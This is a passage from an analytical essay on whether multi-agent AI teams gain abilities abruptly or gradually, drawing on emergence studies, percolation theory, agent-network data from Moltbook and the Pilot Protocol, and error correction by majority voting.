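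Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and others whose results are harder to explain by scoring. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how much of the biographies each model learned. The amount learned jumped sharply as they increased the model's size or the share of biographies, and both jumps were visible in the loss itself. Below a critical share, models memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

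Evidence from large numbers of models points towards smooth change. Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analysed nearly 6,000 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But these models differ in design and training, and if each type has a threshold at a different size, an average over all of them will look smooth.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, showed that a jump can reflect a real difference between individual models and still come from a gradual change in how often training succeeds. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They did 200 training runs at each network size, varying only the random starting conditions. At many sizes the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had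 mostly failed. As network size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

The clusters remained when the measure was changed from exact-match accuracy to a continuous one, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The same split appeared in a small language model after part of it was reset and it was retrained 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 10% exam questions in the mixture, some models answered in the required multiple-choice format and others almost never did. With more than 20%, all of them answered in that format.

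A researcher who trains only one model at each size could easily mistake such a pattern for a threshold. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. Single runs at each size will give two failures followed by two successes nearly one time in four. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change that wasn't an accident of sampling. No runs succeeded in the smallest networks, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But this minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the usual scaling curve would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

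Teams of agents may behave in the same way. A project's success might depend on how the orchestrator happens to divide it at the start, in which case identical teams would either do well or fail completely. An average over a few runs would hide this split, and a single run at each team size could show a jump by chance. Experimenters would need many runs at each size to distinguish a gradually rising chance of success from a real threshold.

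The evidence for jumps in very small models is weaker. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250 of training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose sharply, from about 1.5 characters towards 2.5, and the number of different misspelled words peaked, then collapsed. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong argue that scoring can't explain the change because several continuous measures shifted together.

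But their measures depend on an all-or-nothing label, because a string counts as a correct word only if it appears in the training text. The model gets credit for "you" only when all three letters are right, so gradual improvement on individual letters could produce a rapid rise in complete words, just as p^L predicts. Because the measures share this label, their agreement is weaker evidence. Hong and Hong tested one model size on one small text and left the question of how the change varies with scale to future work. Their result shows that an interesting change during training can be invisible in the loss, but not that the change was a phase transition.

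### When only the finished job matters

An all-or-nothing score is sometimes the right one. Suppose a cyberattack needs 50 steps and does no damage until the last one, so completing 45 does no harm. If r, the chance of completing each step, rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the attack's chance of success rises from 8% to 61%. That increase is just as dangerous when a partial-credit score shows only a small improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about, and they knew of no research on whether human judgments have thresholds.

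This objection is right about consequences, but it doesn't make the increase unpredictable. Someone who measured the reliability of each step would see it rise from 0.90 to 0.95 while complete attacks were still rare, and could calculate the effect of a further rise. A safety rule based only on completed attacks would miss this warning. But the calculation works only if evaluators know the steps, and a team of agents might find a route that nobody had thought to test.

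Retries make an attack dangerous at a lower r. At r = 0.95, one attempt at the 50-step attack succeeds 8% of the time, but at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 55% of the time. At r = 0.90, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 5%. If attackers can try repeatedly without alerting anyone, a test that allows one attempt will understate the risk. Some attacks also do damage when they only partly succeed, for example by exposing passwords, and their harm grows more gradually than the success rate of the complete attack.

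### What remains open for teams

By 2026, few researchers defended either extreme. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao recommends that anyone claiming emergence first try a continuous score, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts and look for internal signs of progress that precede the jump.

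Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that emergent abilities are those that arise from the cooperation of many simple components, and that arguments about metrics and loss thresholds miss this. Berti and colleagues similarly consider an ability most convincingly emergent if a relatively simple mechanism inside the model explains it. An ability could emerge gradually under either definition, so neither helps predict how quickly a team of agents will improve.

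Speaking about larger language models, Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. The remark doesn't apply to teams, which can solve problems that none of their members could solve alone.

The scoring argument establishes that a jump in whole-job success is poor evidence of a jump in the underlying skills. If r is known and changes smoothly, even a very steep rise in r^k is predictable. For single models, the assumption of smoothness had strong support, because Wei and colleagues could cite scaling curves for the loss that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the reliability of handoffs between agents. The statistical model Kim and colleagues fitted to team performance left most of the variation unexplained.

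Interaction could also make r change abruptly. An agent may complete its part only if a fact held elsewhere in the network can reach it. If such facts spread widely only once the network has enough links, r could jump as links are added. Some theorists think that abilities appear in a single model in a similar way, once enough of its pieces of knowledge connect. Partial credit for each handoff would not smooth out such a jump. To detect one, experimenters would have to add agents or links in small steps and check whether the success rate of individual handoffs, not just of whole jobs, changes sharply.

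## The case for jumps: a network that becomes connected

The idea that extra links could abruptly change what a system can do long predates language-model agents. In *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (1987), Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg argued that a large AI system would suddenly begin to behave as a whole once its parts had enough connections.

A simple model is a chain reaction in which one process triggers z others on average, each of those triggers z more, and so on. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the average number of processes u steps from the start is z^u, so the expected total is 1 + z + z² + …, which equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1. The total is 2 processes at z = 0.5, 10 at z = 0.9 and 100 at z = 0.99. When z is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

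In a real system the chain has to stop somewhere, and a small change in z matters far more in a larger system, where chains can run longer. Suppose z rises from 0.9 to 1.1. If chains stop after 10 steps, the average total goes from 7 to about 19. If they stop after 100 steps, it goes from 10 to about 150,000.

Huberman and Hogg applied this to search. Suppose a program faces ten options at every step, one of them right, and a rule of thumb lets each wrong option through with probability p. The branching ratio is then z = 10p. If z is below 1 and the path is long, the program examines on average (2 − z − p)/(2(1 − z)) positions for each step towards the goal. This average is about 1.5 when p is 0.05, 5 when p is 0.09 and 46 when p is 0.099. When p is above 0.1, the work grows exponentially with the length of the path. A slightly better rule of thumb could therefore turn an impractical search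 into an easy one with the same number of processors.

Shrager and colleagues tested the connectivity prediction the same year, in networks of 100 nodes where each active node excites its neighbours. According to Luu, they kept one node permanently active and raised the mean degree from 0.4 to 2. The share of active nodes began to climb when the mean degree was a little above the predicted critical point of 1, and the curve was rounded, as expected in such a small network. Results varied most from run to run near the critical point. Luu finds none of this very surprising, because the models closely resemble percolation (the formation of large connected clusters as links or nodes are added), which physicists already knew has a phase transition.

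### How a random network becomes connected

The standard example is the random graph that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. Each pair of N agents has the same small probability of being linked, chosen so that the mean degree is c. When c is low, the network consists of many small groups with no links between them. Once c is high enough, one group, called the giant component, contains a fixed share S of all the agents, however large N is.

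A short argument gives its size. Pick any agent. It is outside the giant component only if none of its links leads there. The chance that a particular other agent both has a link to it and belongs to the giant component is about (c/N)·S. The chance that this is true of none of the N others is (1 − cS/N)^N, which approaches e^(−cS) as N grows. But the chance that an agent is outside the giant component is also 1 − S, by definition. Therefore

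S = 1 − e^(−cS)

This equation always has the solution S = 0, which is the only solution when c is 1 or less. When c is above 1, a second, positive solution gives the size of the giant component. The component contains 18% of all agents at c = 1.1, 58% at 1.5, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3.

This is a continuous phase transition. Just above the critical point, S is approximately 2(c − 1), so raising the mean degree from 0.99 to 1.00 brings no agents into the giant component, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.01 brings in about 2% of them. In a finite network, the slope of S changes gradually around the critical point instead of abruptly. At c = 1, the largest group in a network of N agents has on the order of N^(2/3) members, which is around 10% of a network of 1,000 agents and 1% of a network of a million.

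Adding agents takes a network past this point only if it also raises the mean degree. If any two agents have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a link, the mean degree is roughly N/1,000, so the giant component begins to form at about 1,000 agents and includes 80% of them at 2,000. If agents instead keep an average of three partners each as the network grows, the mean degree stays at 3 and the network gets no closer to a threshold. Falling transaction costs, which let each agent deal with more partners, are therefore more likely to produce this kind of transition than adding agents alone.

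Growth can even break a network that needs every agent to be connected. Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, who used random graphs to study hard search problems in 1991, noted that the chance that a graph is completely connected also has a sharp threshold, which depends on the graph's size. When a large random network is almost connected, the agents still cut off are usually ones with no links. A random network of N agents with mean degree c has about N·e^(−c) of these, so the chance that there are none is roughly exp(−N·e^(−c)). At a mean degree of 9, that chance is 88% for 1,000 agents, 29% for 10,000 and practically zero for 100,000. A protocol that needs a reply from every agent could work well in a pilot and fail when the same network grows a hundredfold.

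### A job for five specialists

Suppose a job needs five specialists, scattered at random through a large network, who can combine their work only if all five are in the giant component. If each specialism has only one agent, the chance of success is roughly S^5. The last column of the table gives the chance of success if each specialism has ten agents and any one of them will do.

| Mean degree | Share of agents in the giant component | Success with one agent per specialism | Success with ten agents per specialism |
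|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 32% | nearly 100% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 74% | nearly 100% |

Part of the jump in the third column is the kind that all-or-nothing scoring produces. As the mean degree rises from 1.1 to 2, the giant component becomes four to five times larger, while the success rate becomes about 1,900 times larger. The extra growth comes entirely from raising S to the fifth power.

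But requiring all five specialists also makes the real threshold harder to see. S rises fastest at the critical point, a mean degree of 1, where the first extra 0.1 adds 18 percentage points. S^5 is almost flat there and rises fastest at a mean degree of about 1.9, where another 0.1 adds only 5 or 6 points. Someone who counted finished jobs would put the threshold at nearly twice its true value. Scoring each specialist separately would reveal the sharp bend at 1, because the average share of the five who are in the giant component is S. This is the opposite of the effect that partial credit has on a chain of independent handoffs.

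The two curves move closer together again when there are spare specialists. With ten agents per specialism, the group needs only one of each in the giant component, which probably contains one even when it is small. With 100 per specialism in a network of ten million agents, the success rate would rise from close to zero at a mean degree of 1.00 to about 90% at 1.02. A continuous change in connectivity can therefore produce almost a jump in capability, provided that many agents have each skill and lack only access to one another.

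### Hubs make the change more gradual

Links between agents are rarely spread as evenly as in a random graph. A few agents, such as orchestrators and popular tools, may have hundreds of links, and these hubs lower the threshold.

The reason is that following a link is more likely to lead to a well-connected agent than to a poorly connected one. An agent with 20 links is at the end of 20 times as many links as an agent with one. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees, the agent at the end of a random link has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average. One of these leads back, so a chain of contacts keeps growing only if at least one other remains on average. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, gives the resulting Molloy–Reed condition for a giant component:

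⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 2

In a random graph with mean degree c, ⟨k²⟩ equals c² + c, so the condition for a giant component reduces to c > 1. Other networks can meet the condition with fewer links. If 60% of agents have no links, 39% have one and 1% have 20, and the links are otherwise random, the mean degree is only 0.59. But the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is 7.4, and about 14% of the agents belong to a giant component. A graph with the same number of links placed uniformly at random would have no giant component.

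In some networks the threshold vanishes. If the share of agents with k links falls off as k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3, then ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows. An infinite network of this type keeps a giant component even if only a tiny random share of its links remains. That component is also tiny, so the network doesn't become capable at once. With γ = 2.5, the component's size is at first proportional to the square of the share of links that remain, so it grows smoothly from zero and there is no critical point to forecast.

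A team with a single orchestrator is the extreme case. Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat team had a mean degree of just under 2, counting only the links to the lead. A random graph with that mean degree would leave about 20% of the agents outside the giant component, but the lead connected all of them. Most engineered teams are connected from the start, so there is no reason to expect them to cross this threshold as they grow. They can still cross it in the other direction. With only the links to the lead, the Fermat team would become 999 isolated agents if it lost the lead.

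### Mutual dependence can produce a leap

So far, one link has been enough to bring an agent into the giant component. The transition can be discontinuous if an agent needs several working partners, each of which also needs several.

Suppose an agent is useful only while it has links to at least three other useful agents, perhaps because it accepts a result only after three others have checked it. We can find the agents that can keep working by removing every agent with fewer than three links, then removing any neighbours this leaves with fewer than three, and repeating until every remaining agent has at least three. Mathematicians call the remaining network the 3-core.

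In a large random graph there is practically no 3-core until the mean degree reaches about 3.35. It then appears all at once with about 27% of the agents, and grows to 45% at a mean degree of 3.5 and 66% at 4. At 3.35, roughly 96% of agents already belong to the giant component, so a map of which agents can reach each other would not show that a 3-core was about to form. A 3-core containing only 1% of the agents isn't possible in such a network because its members would have too few links to one another for each to have at least three.

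The 3-core is the largest group of agents that can keep working once active, but it may never start. If every agent waits for three active partners before acting, none will act, even in a very dense network. Whether the group starts working depends on the protocol, for example on whether agents begin without waiting for partners and stop only if too few respond.

Dependence between two networks has a similar effect. Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied this after a blackout in Italy in which failing power stations shut down parts of a communication network, which in turn caused more power stations to fail. In a version with agents, each agent that writes code might rely on one particular agent in a second network to test it, and each tester might rely on its programmer. A pair works only if each member belongs to the large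 working group in its own network. If both networks are random graphs with mean degree c, the share of working pairs satisfies

S = (1 − e^(−cS))²

Because of the square, S = 0 remains the only solution until c reaches about 2.46, where S jumps to 51%. Whether S jumps depends on how strict the dependence between the networks is. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed later in 2010 that the transition becomes continuous again if only a small enough share of the nodes depend on the other network. A programmer who can turn to any of several testers is much less vulnerable than one who has to wait for a particular tester.

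Groups can also leap when agents follow one another's behaviour. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, use a model in which agents abandon a norm at a rate μ and adopt it after meeting other adopters, either singly or in groups. In its simplest form, an agent adopts only after meeting two adopters at once. If ρ is the share of adopters and β the strength of group influence, then

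dρ/dt = −μρ + β(1 − ρ)ρ²

The norm can persist only if βρ(1 − ρ) = μ for some share ρ of agents holding it. Since ρ(1 − ρ) is at most 1/4, β must be at least 4μ. At that threshold, the sustainable share jumps from zero to 50%. At β = 5μ, the norm dies out if fewer than about 28% of agents hold it at the start and settles at about 72% if more do.

Lu and colleagues found the same kind of tipping when they ran 1,040 simulations of agents that followed fixed rules in a cooperation game. They varied the share of agents that held a norm at the start. In groups of three with majority rule, final adoption was 1.6% when that share was 5% and 96.6% when it was 15%. At 10%, runs ended with adoption close to either zero or 96%, and none ended between 30% and 70%.

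When agents interacted in pairs, an initial 5% was enough for the norm to reach about 91% of them, so these results don't show that groups of three are better at anything. The group rule made the change abrupt by delaying it, and the 3-core works the same way. A network whose members each need several partners requires more links before it changes than one where a single contact is enough, but the change is then large.

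### Percolation as a model of ability

Being connected is useful only if it lets agents do something new. Two percolation models are attempts to link connectivity to new abilities, one for learning inside a single neural network and one for signals passing between simple units.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sentences from an invented language. A grammar fixed the order of the parts of speech, and a second set of rules fixed which properties each thing could have, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The models rarely saw the same sentence twice. Performance on several narrower tasks began to improve suddenly once a model had learned the grammar and the property rules.

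To explain the timing, they compared learning to percolation on a graph with things on one side and properties on the other. Each thing-property pair the model has learned is a link. While the links form only small clusters, the model can infer little about most things from what it knows about one. Once the links form a giant component, the model can in principle use chains of shared properties to judge pairs it has never seen. In such a random graph with n things and m properties, the giant component appears after about √(nm) pairs. For 900 things and 10,000 properties, that is 3,000 pairs out of a possible 9 million.

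The percolation model predicted how the point of sudden improvement would shift when the researchers changed the structure of the data. This is better evidence than a curve that looks like a phase transition. But the researchers built the language around a graph of things and properties, and ordinary text may not be so neatly structured. The nodes are also pieces of knowledge inside one model, not agents. The closest counterpart in an agent network would be a shared record in which separate findings start to support one another.

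Lubana and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of emergence. An ability is emergent only if performance on a task improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at the same time, and the improvement coincides with the model learning a structure that those tasks need. The second condition can't rule out a scoring effect, because all-or-nothing tests that depend on one smoothly improving skill would also jump together. The third is more useful because an evaluator can measure the structure directly. In a network of agents, the evaluator would track the giant component or the 3-core alongside the rate of finished jobs.

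*Functional Percolation* (Wilkerson, 2026) studies a system closer to a network of agents, though its units are far simpler. Wilkerson built random graphs of 10,000 nodes, chose five nodes as inputs and switched them on and off in all 32 combinations. Any other node turned on if at least a tenth of its neighbours were on. Each node's responses to the 32 combinations define a logical function of the five inputs, such as "on if input 1 or input 4 is on".

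Near a mean degree of 1, the nodes' functions became more complex and more varied, and information began to flow far beyond each input's neighbourhood. The variety of responses peaked slightly above the critical point and then declined a little, while information flow kept increasing with the number of links. Wilkerson concludes that a network near the critical point best balances complexity and variety in its nodes' functions, and suggests that this may hold for many systems in which influence spreads locally.

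That conclusion needs a model whose nodes are harder to turn on. At a mean degree near 1, almost every node has fewer than ten neighbours, so one active neighbour is enough to turn it on. A node therefore turns on whenever an active input can reach it, and the network can compute only functions of the form "on if any of these inputs is on". There are at most 32 of these, out of more than 4 billion possible functions of five inputs. The number of inputs that affect a typical node is roughly 5S², which is 0.2 at a mean degree of 1.1, 1.7 at 1.5 and 3.2 at 2. The transition in function here is little more than the transition in connectivity measured in another way.

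Unlike a node in a basic percolation model, a language-model agent can receive a fact and ignore it, misunderstand it or pass on a distorted version. Percolation shows when a fact could reach the agents, but the outcome also depends on what they do with it.

### Connected, but no more capable

De Domenico calls connectedness "a minimum requirement" for living systems. Likewise, two specialist agents can't combine their work without a path between them, but they may not combine it even when a path exists. Studies published in 2026 show how large the difference between being connected and combining work can be.

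Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, studied fault diagnosis from incomplete evidence. They first built artificial cases in which pieces of evidence formed a random graph with a mean degree of 4 and an observer saw each piece with probability φ. The visible evidence then has a mean degree of 4φ, so a giant component should appear at φ = 0.25. The measured critical point was 0.38 with 200 nodes, 0.36 with 500, 0.32 with 1,000 and 0.28 with 2,000. It approached the theoretical value as the graph grew, but even with 1,000 nodes it was nearly 30% too high. For a team of a few hundred agents, the formula for infinite networks should be off by at least this much.

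A connected path from the symptoms to the cause existed in half of the cases only when φ reached about 0.5, twice the theoretical threshold. Even with equally well-connected evidence, success at finding the cause depended on how a method used that evidence. On graphs of 500 nodes with misleading hubs, a method that followed chains of relevant evidence identified the cause at best 62.5% of the time, close to the 67.5% of an ideal statistical method. A method that picked well-connected nodes identified it 21% of the time.

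Henry and colleagues then examined diagnoses of real Wi-Fi faults that a group of language-model runs had made from recorded network traffic. Comparing and reconciling the separate drafts raised the score for citing the right evidence from about 0.85 to about 0.96. If percolation explained the improvement, reconciliation should have joined scattered evidence into one large cluster, but the share of evidence in the largest cluster didn't measurably change. In one of the two comparisons, reconciliation roughly halved the share of cited evidence connected to nothing else, from 15% to 7%. So the group improved without becoming more connected, apparently by dropping irrelevant material.

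Better-connected evidence correlated with more accurate diagnoses, by up to 0.67, but this may be because larger recordings contain more evidence, have more connections and are easier to diagnose. In a separate set of 103 cases, no measure of connectivity reliably predicted a correct answer after the researchers controlled for recording size and corrected for the number of measures tried. The sample was too small to exclude a modest effect. Studies of agents could easily confuse connectivity with size in the same way, because networks with more links often also have more agents, computation and information.

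Calin (2026), in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, mapped a network that nobody had laid out in advance. The Pilot Protocol lets AI agents find one another and exchange encrypted messages once both agree to trust each other. On 11 February 2026, the network had 626 agents and 1,567 trust links, for a mean degree of 5.01. The giant component contained 412 agents (65.8%), and the second-largest component contained 36. Another 66 agents had no links.

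The network appears to have been well past the point at which a giant component forms, although Calin writes that this share places it "near the percolation threshold". As Calin also notes, the critical mean degree for a random graph is 1, and this network's was 5. A random graph with that mean degree would have a giant component of about 622 agents, more than 99% of the total. Even a random graph with a giant component of only 65.8% would have a mean degree of 1.63, well above the critical value. The network's hubs make Calin's claim even less plausible, because the best-connected agent had 39 links and Calin's figures imply a Molloy–Reed ratio of at least 9, while a giant component forms once the ratio exceeds 2.

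The giant component is small because the agents' links are heavily clustered. Two agents with a common partner were about 47 times as likely to be linked as they would be in a random graph. A link between two agents that can already reach each other doesn't enlarge the component, so a network can have thousands of links and still be disconnected. Agents also tended to trust others that had registered at about the same time, which favours small closed groups.

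More links of the same kind would probably enlarge this network's giant component slowly. But a single link joining the group of 36 to the giant component would raise its share from 65.8% to 71.6%, and someone watching the network could see beforehand which groups might merge.

None of this shows what the agents could do. Calin, whose company runs the network, could see who trusted whom but not what they wrote, how often they wrote or whether they finished any work together. The data come from a single day, so they can't show how the network grew. Calin believes that most of the agents discovered and installed the software on their own, but people set up some for testing, and the data don't distinguish the two. About 64% of agents had registered trust in themselves, which Calin thinks may come from automated set-up scripts. If scripts also chose many of the other links, the pattern is weak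 evidence of how agents choose partners.

Moltbook, a much larger network, shows more clearly what agents do when any of them can reply to any other. This social platform for AI agents opened in January 2026 and soon had 1.6 million registered accounts. Lu and colleagues analysed 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments that 174,458 active agents wrote in its first months, and found that 93.5% of the posts received no reply.

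The conversations that did take place were lopsided. Lu and colleagues scored how equally the members of each discussion took part, from 0 for complete domination to 1 for full equality. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference. Lu and colleagues use the term topological collapse for the pattern they found, in which a few hubs attract comments from agents that don't interact with each other. A star-shaped discussion like this is connected, and the Molloy–Reed condition favours networks with many such stars, but a star combines five specialists' work poorly if none of them answers the others.

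One problem with the data is that two thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of belonging to a coordinated set of fake accounts, such as posting in bursts or duplicating content. Removing these agents reduced the average discussion from about 10 members to between 5 and 6, and participation remained very unequal. Another problem is that Moltbook was never purely a society of machines, since at least 35% of the profiled agents had verified links to human-run social media accounts.

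Lu and colleagues conclude that the pattern of interaction limits collective behaviour more than the agents' intelligence does, but the evidence is mixed. They estimate that a norm would need more than 30% initial support to spread on Moltbook, and contrast this with the 6.5% of posts that received replies. But the share of posts with replies doesn't measure support for a norm, so the comparison doesn't show how far the platform is from a transition.

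The experimenters also put 22 language models from ten companies into the same small networks. The score for equal participation was nearly identical for every model, unsurprisingly, because the experimenters had fixed who interacted with whom. Under the same conditions, adoption of a norm ranged from almost zero with GLM-5 to almost universal with GPT-5.4. At least in these experiments, changing the model could move a group from one extreme to the other without adding any links, so the choice of model could matter as much as any threshold in the network.

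## The case for jumps: correction that outpaces error

Links carry mistakes as well as facts, so a connected network does well only if it removes errors faster than its members make or copy them. When the two rates are nearly equal, a small change in either can decide whether errors die out or take over. This can happen even in a network where every agent could reach every other from the start.

### Voting and the 50% threshold

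Majority voting is the simplest way for a group to correct its members' errors. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if people judge a yes-or-no question independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right when each person is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong when each is right less than half the time. That is why, in the earlier example, raising individual accuracy from 45% to 55% took 1,001 independent voters from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

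The threshold is an individual accuracy of 50%, and adding agents only makes the jump there sharper. Near that point, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for 101 voters and 1.6 for 1,001. The majority's success rate therefore rises from 10% to 90% as individual accuracy goes from 44% to 56% with 101 voters, and from 48% to 52% with 1,001. Making this rise ten times as steep takes a hundred times as many voters.

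If each agent's accuracy stays fixed, adding voters never produces a jump. At 55% accuracy the group gradually improves as it grows, and at 45% it gradually gets worse. A developer whose agents are right 45% of the time would find that larger teams do worse than smaller ones, and might give up on voting. Switching to a new model with 55% accuracy would then make the largest team the best, even though each agent's accuracy rose by only ten points.

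### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a dependable computer from components that sometimes fail. He treated error as an essential part of the process rather than an accident. One component, the majority organ, receives three signals and passes on the value that at least two of them share.

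Suppose each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the organ itself gives the opposite of the right output with probability ε. At least two of the three signals are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, so the output is wrong with probability

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the outputs of such organs feed further organs, layer after layer, the error rate settles at a fixed level. When ε is below 1/6 and the first signals are mostly right, that level is

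η* = ½ · (1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε)))

If the organs fail 1% of the time, the error settles at 1.03%. At a failure rate of 10% it settles at 15%, and at 16% it settles at 38%. When the failure rate ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts to 50% whatever the original signals were, so the output carries no information about them. This is a continuous phase transition, because the advantage over guessing shrinks smoothly to zero as ε rises to 1/6.

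Each organ errs with probability at least ε, so von Neumann carried each signal on a bundle of many lines and repeatedly restored the bundle to agreement. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the machine's chance of error to zero. One vote at the end of a long computation wouldn't be enough because, as Gács (1986) explains, information stored anywhere in such a machine decays and has to be actively maintained throughout.

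### A million steps without a mistake

Without correction, a chain of handoffs needs 100% reliability at every step to handle arbitrarily long jobs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a 2026 study of agents on long tasks, found that larger models were more reliable per step but none was perfect on any non-trivial task. It also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error.

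*Beyond pass@1* (2026) similarly found that reliability falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and concluded that errors at different steps are positively correlated. But positive correlation alone would make reliability fall more slowly, as it did when failed handoffs were concentrated in half of the jobs. An error rate that rises during a run is a better explanation.

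Correcting errors at every step can make much longer jobs feasible. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time, working alone, usually failed with more than five or six disks.

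Their system gave each move to a fresh agent. The agent saw the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking new agents about the same move until one answer had k more votes than any other. It then accepted that answer and went on to the next move.

In the worst case, all wrong agents give the same wrong answer. If each agent is right with probability p, the right answer wins the vote on one step with probability

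p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The system completes all s steps with this probability raised to the power s. To reach an overall success rate of t, it therefore needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

The table shows the lead k needed for a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle and the average number of votes per move, about k/(2p − 1).

| Chance that one agent gets a move wrong | Lead required (k) | Average votes per move |
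|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 49% | 421 | about 21,000 |

Correction therefore creates a critical reliability of 50% where the uncorrected chain had none. When agents are more reliable than that, requiring the winning answer to have a large enough lead can always make the chain reliable, but below 50% a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The threshold is lower if wrong agents disagree with one another, because the right answer then only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

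The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate, a job a thousand times longer needs a lead of 6 instead of 4. But in practice, the budget runs out well before accuracy falls to 50%. With k fixed at 3, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle when agents get 0.1% of moves wrong, 34% when they get 1% wrong and about 0.01% when they get 2% wrong. A team with a fixed budget could therefore go from near-certain failure to near-certain success after an improvement that barely changes the agents' scores on an ordinary benchmark.

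Small steps are essential because voting helps only if agents often give exactly the same answer. If each agent made 1,000 moves with a 1% error rate per move, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the job would cost roughly 17,000 times as much as with one move per agent.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and long-outdated OpenAI model, with k = 3. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, treating both as signs that the agent was confused. The system completed the puzzle without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

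The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it divides into a million similar steps and the agents already had a strategy that worked. A short conventional program could also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether agents could carry out a plan, not whether they had the insight to devise one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also voted on how to divide the problem. Increasing k raised the success rate to 100% for five-digit numbers and about 95% for six-digit numbers.

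### When agents make the same mistakes

The formulas for voting assume that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues found that errors in the puzzle mostly were. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. But move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. Across the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than expected if errors were independent, especially when the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

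*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simple model in which all workers occasionally share a failure. Suppose this happens on 5% of questions, and that each worker is wrong 90% of the time on those and 10% of the time on the rest. A single worker is then wrong 14% of the time. A majority vote of nine workers is wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding more workers cannot bring the error below 5%.

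Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a smoother version, in which each agent's judgment combines a component that all agents share with one of its own. If ρ is the correlation between agents' judgments and p their accuracy, with p above 50%, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To see how large ρ is in practice, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether claims matched the evidence, whether mathematical solutions and programs were correct, and whether answers were true or popular misconceptions. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated answers from one model the median was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better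 than a single answer.

At ρ = 0.6, the majority vote of an unlimited number of agents with 80% accuracy would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent. The phase transition also disappears: at individual accuracies of 45% and 55%, the majority would be right 44% and 56% of the time, rather than almost never and almost always, as with independent agents. At 50% individual accuracy, the curve for infinitely many voters is only 1.3 times as steep as for a single agent, and less steep than for three independent voters.

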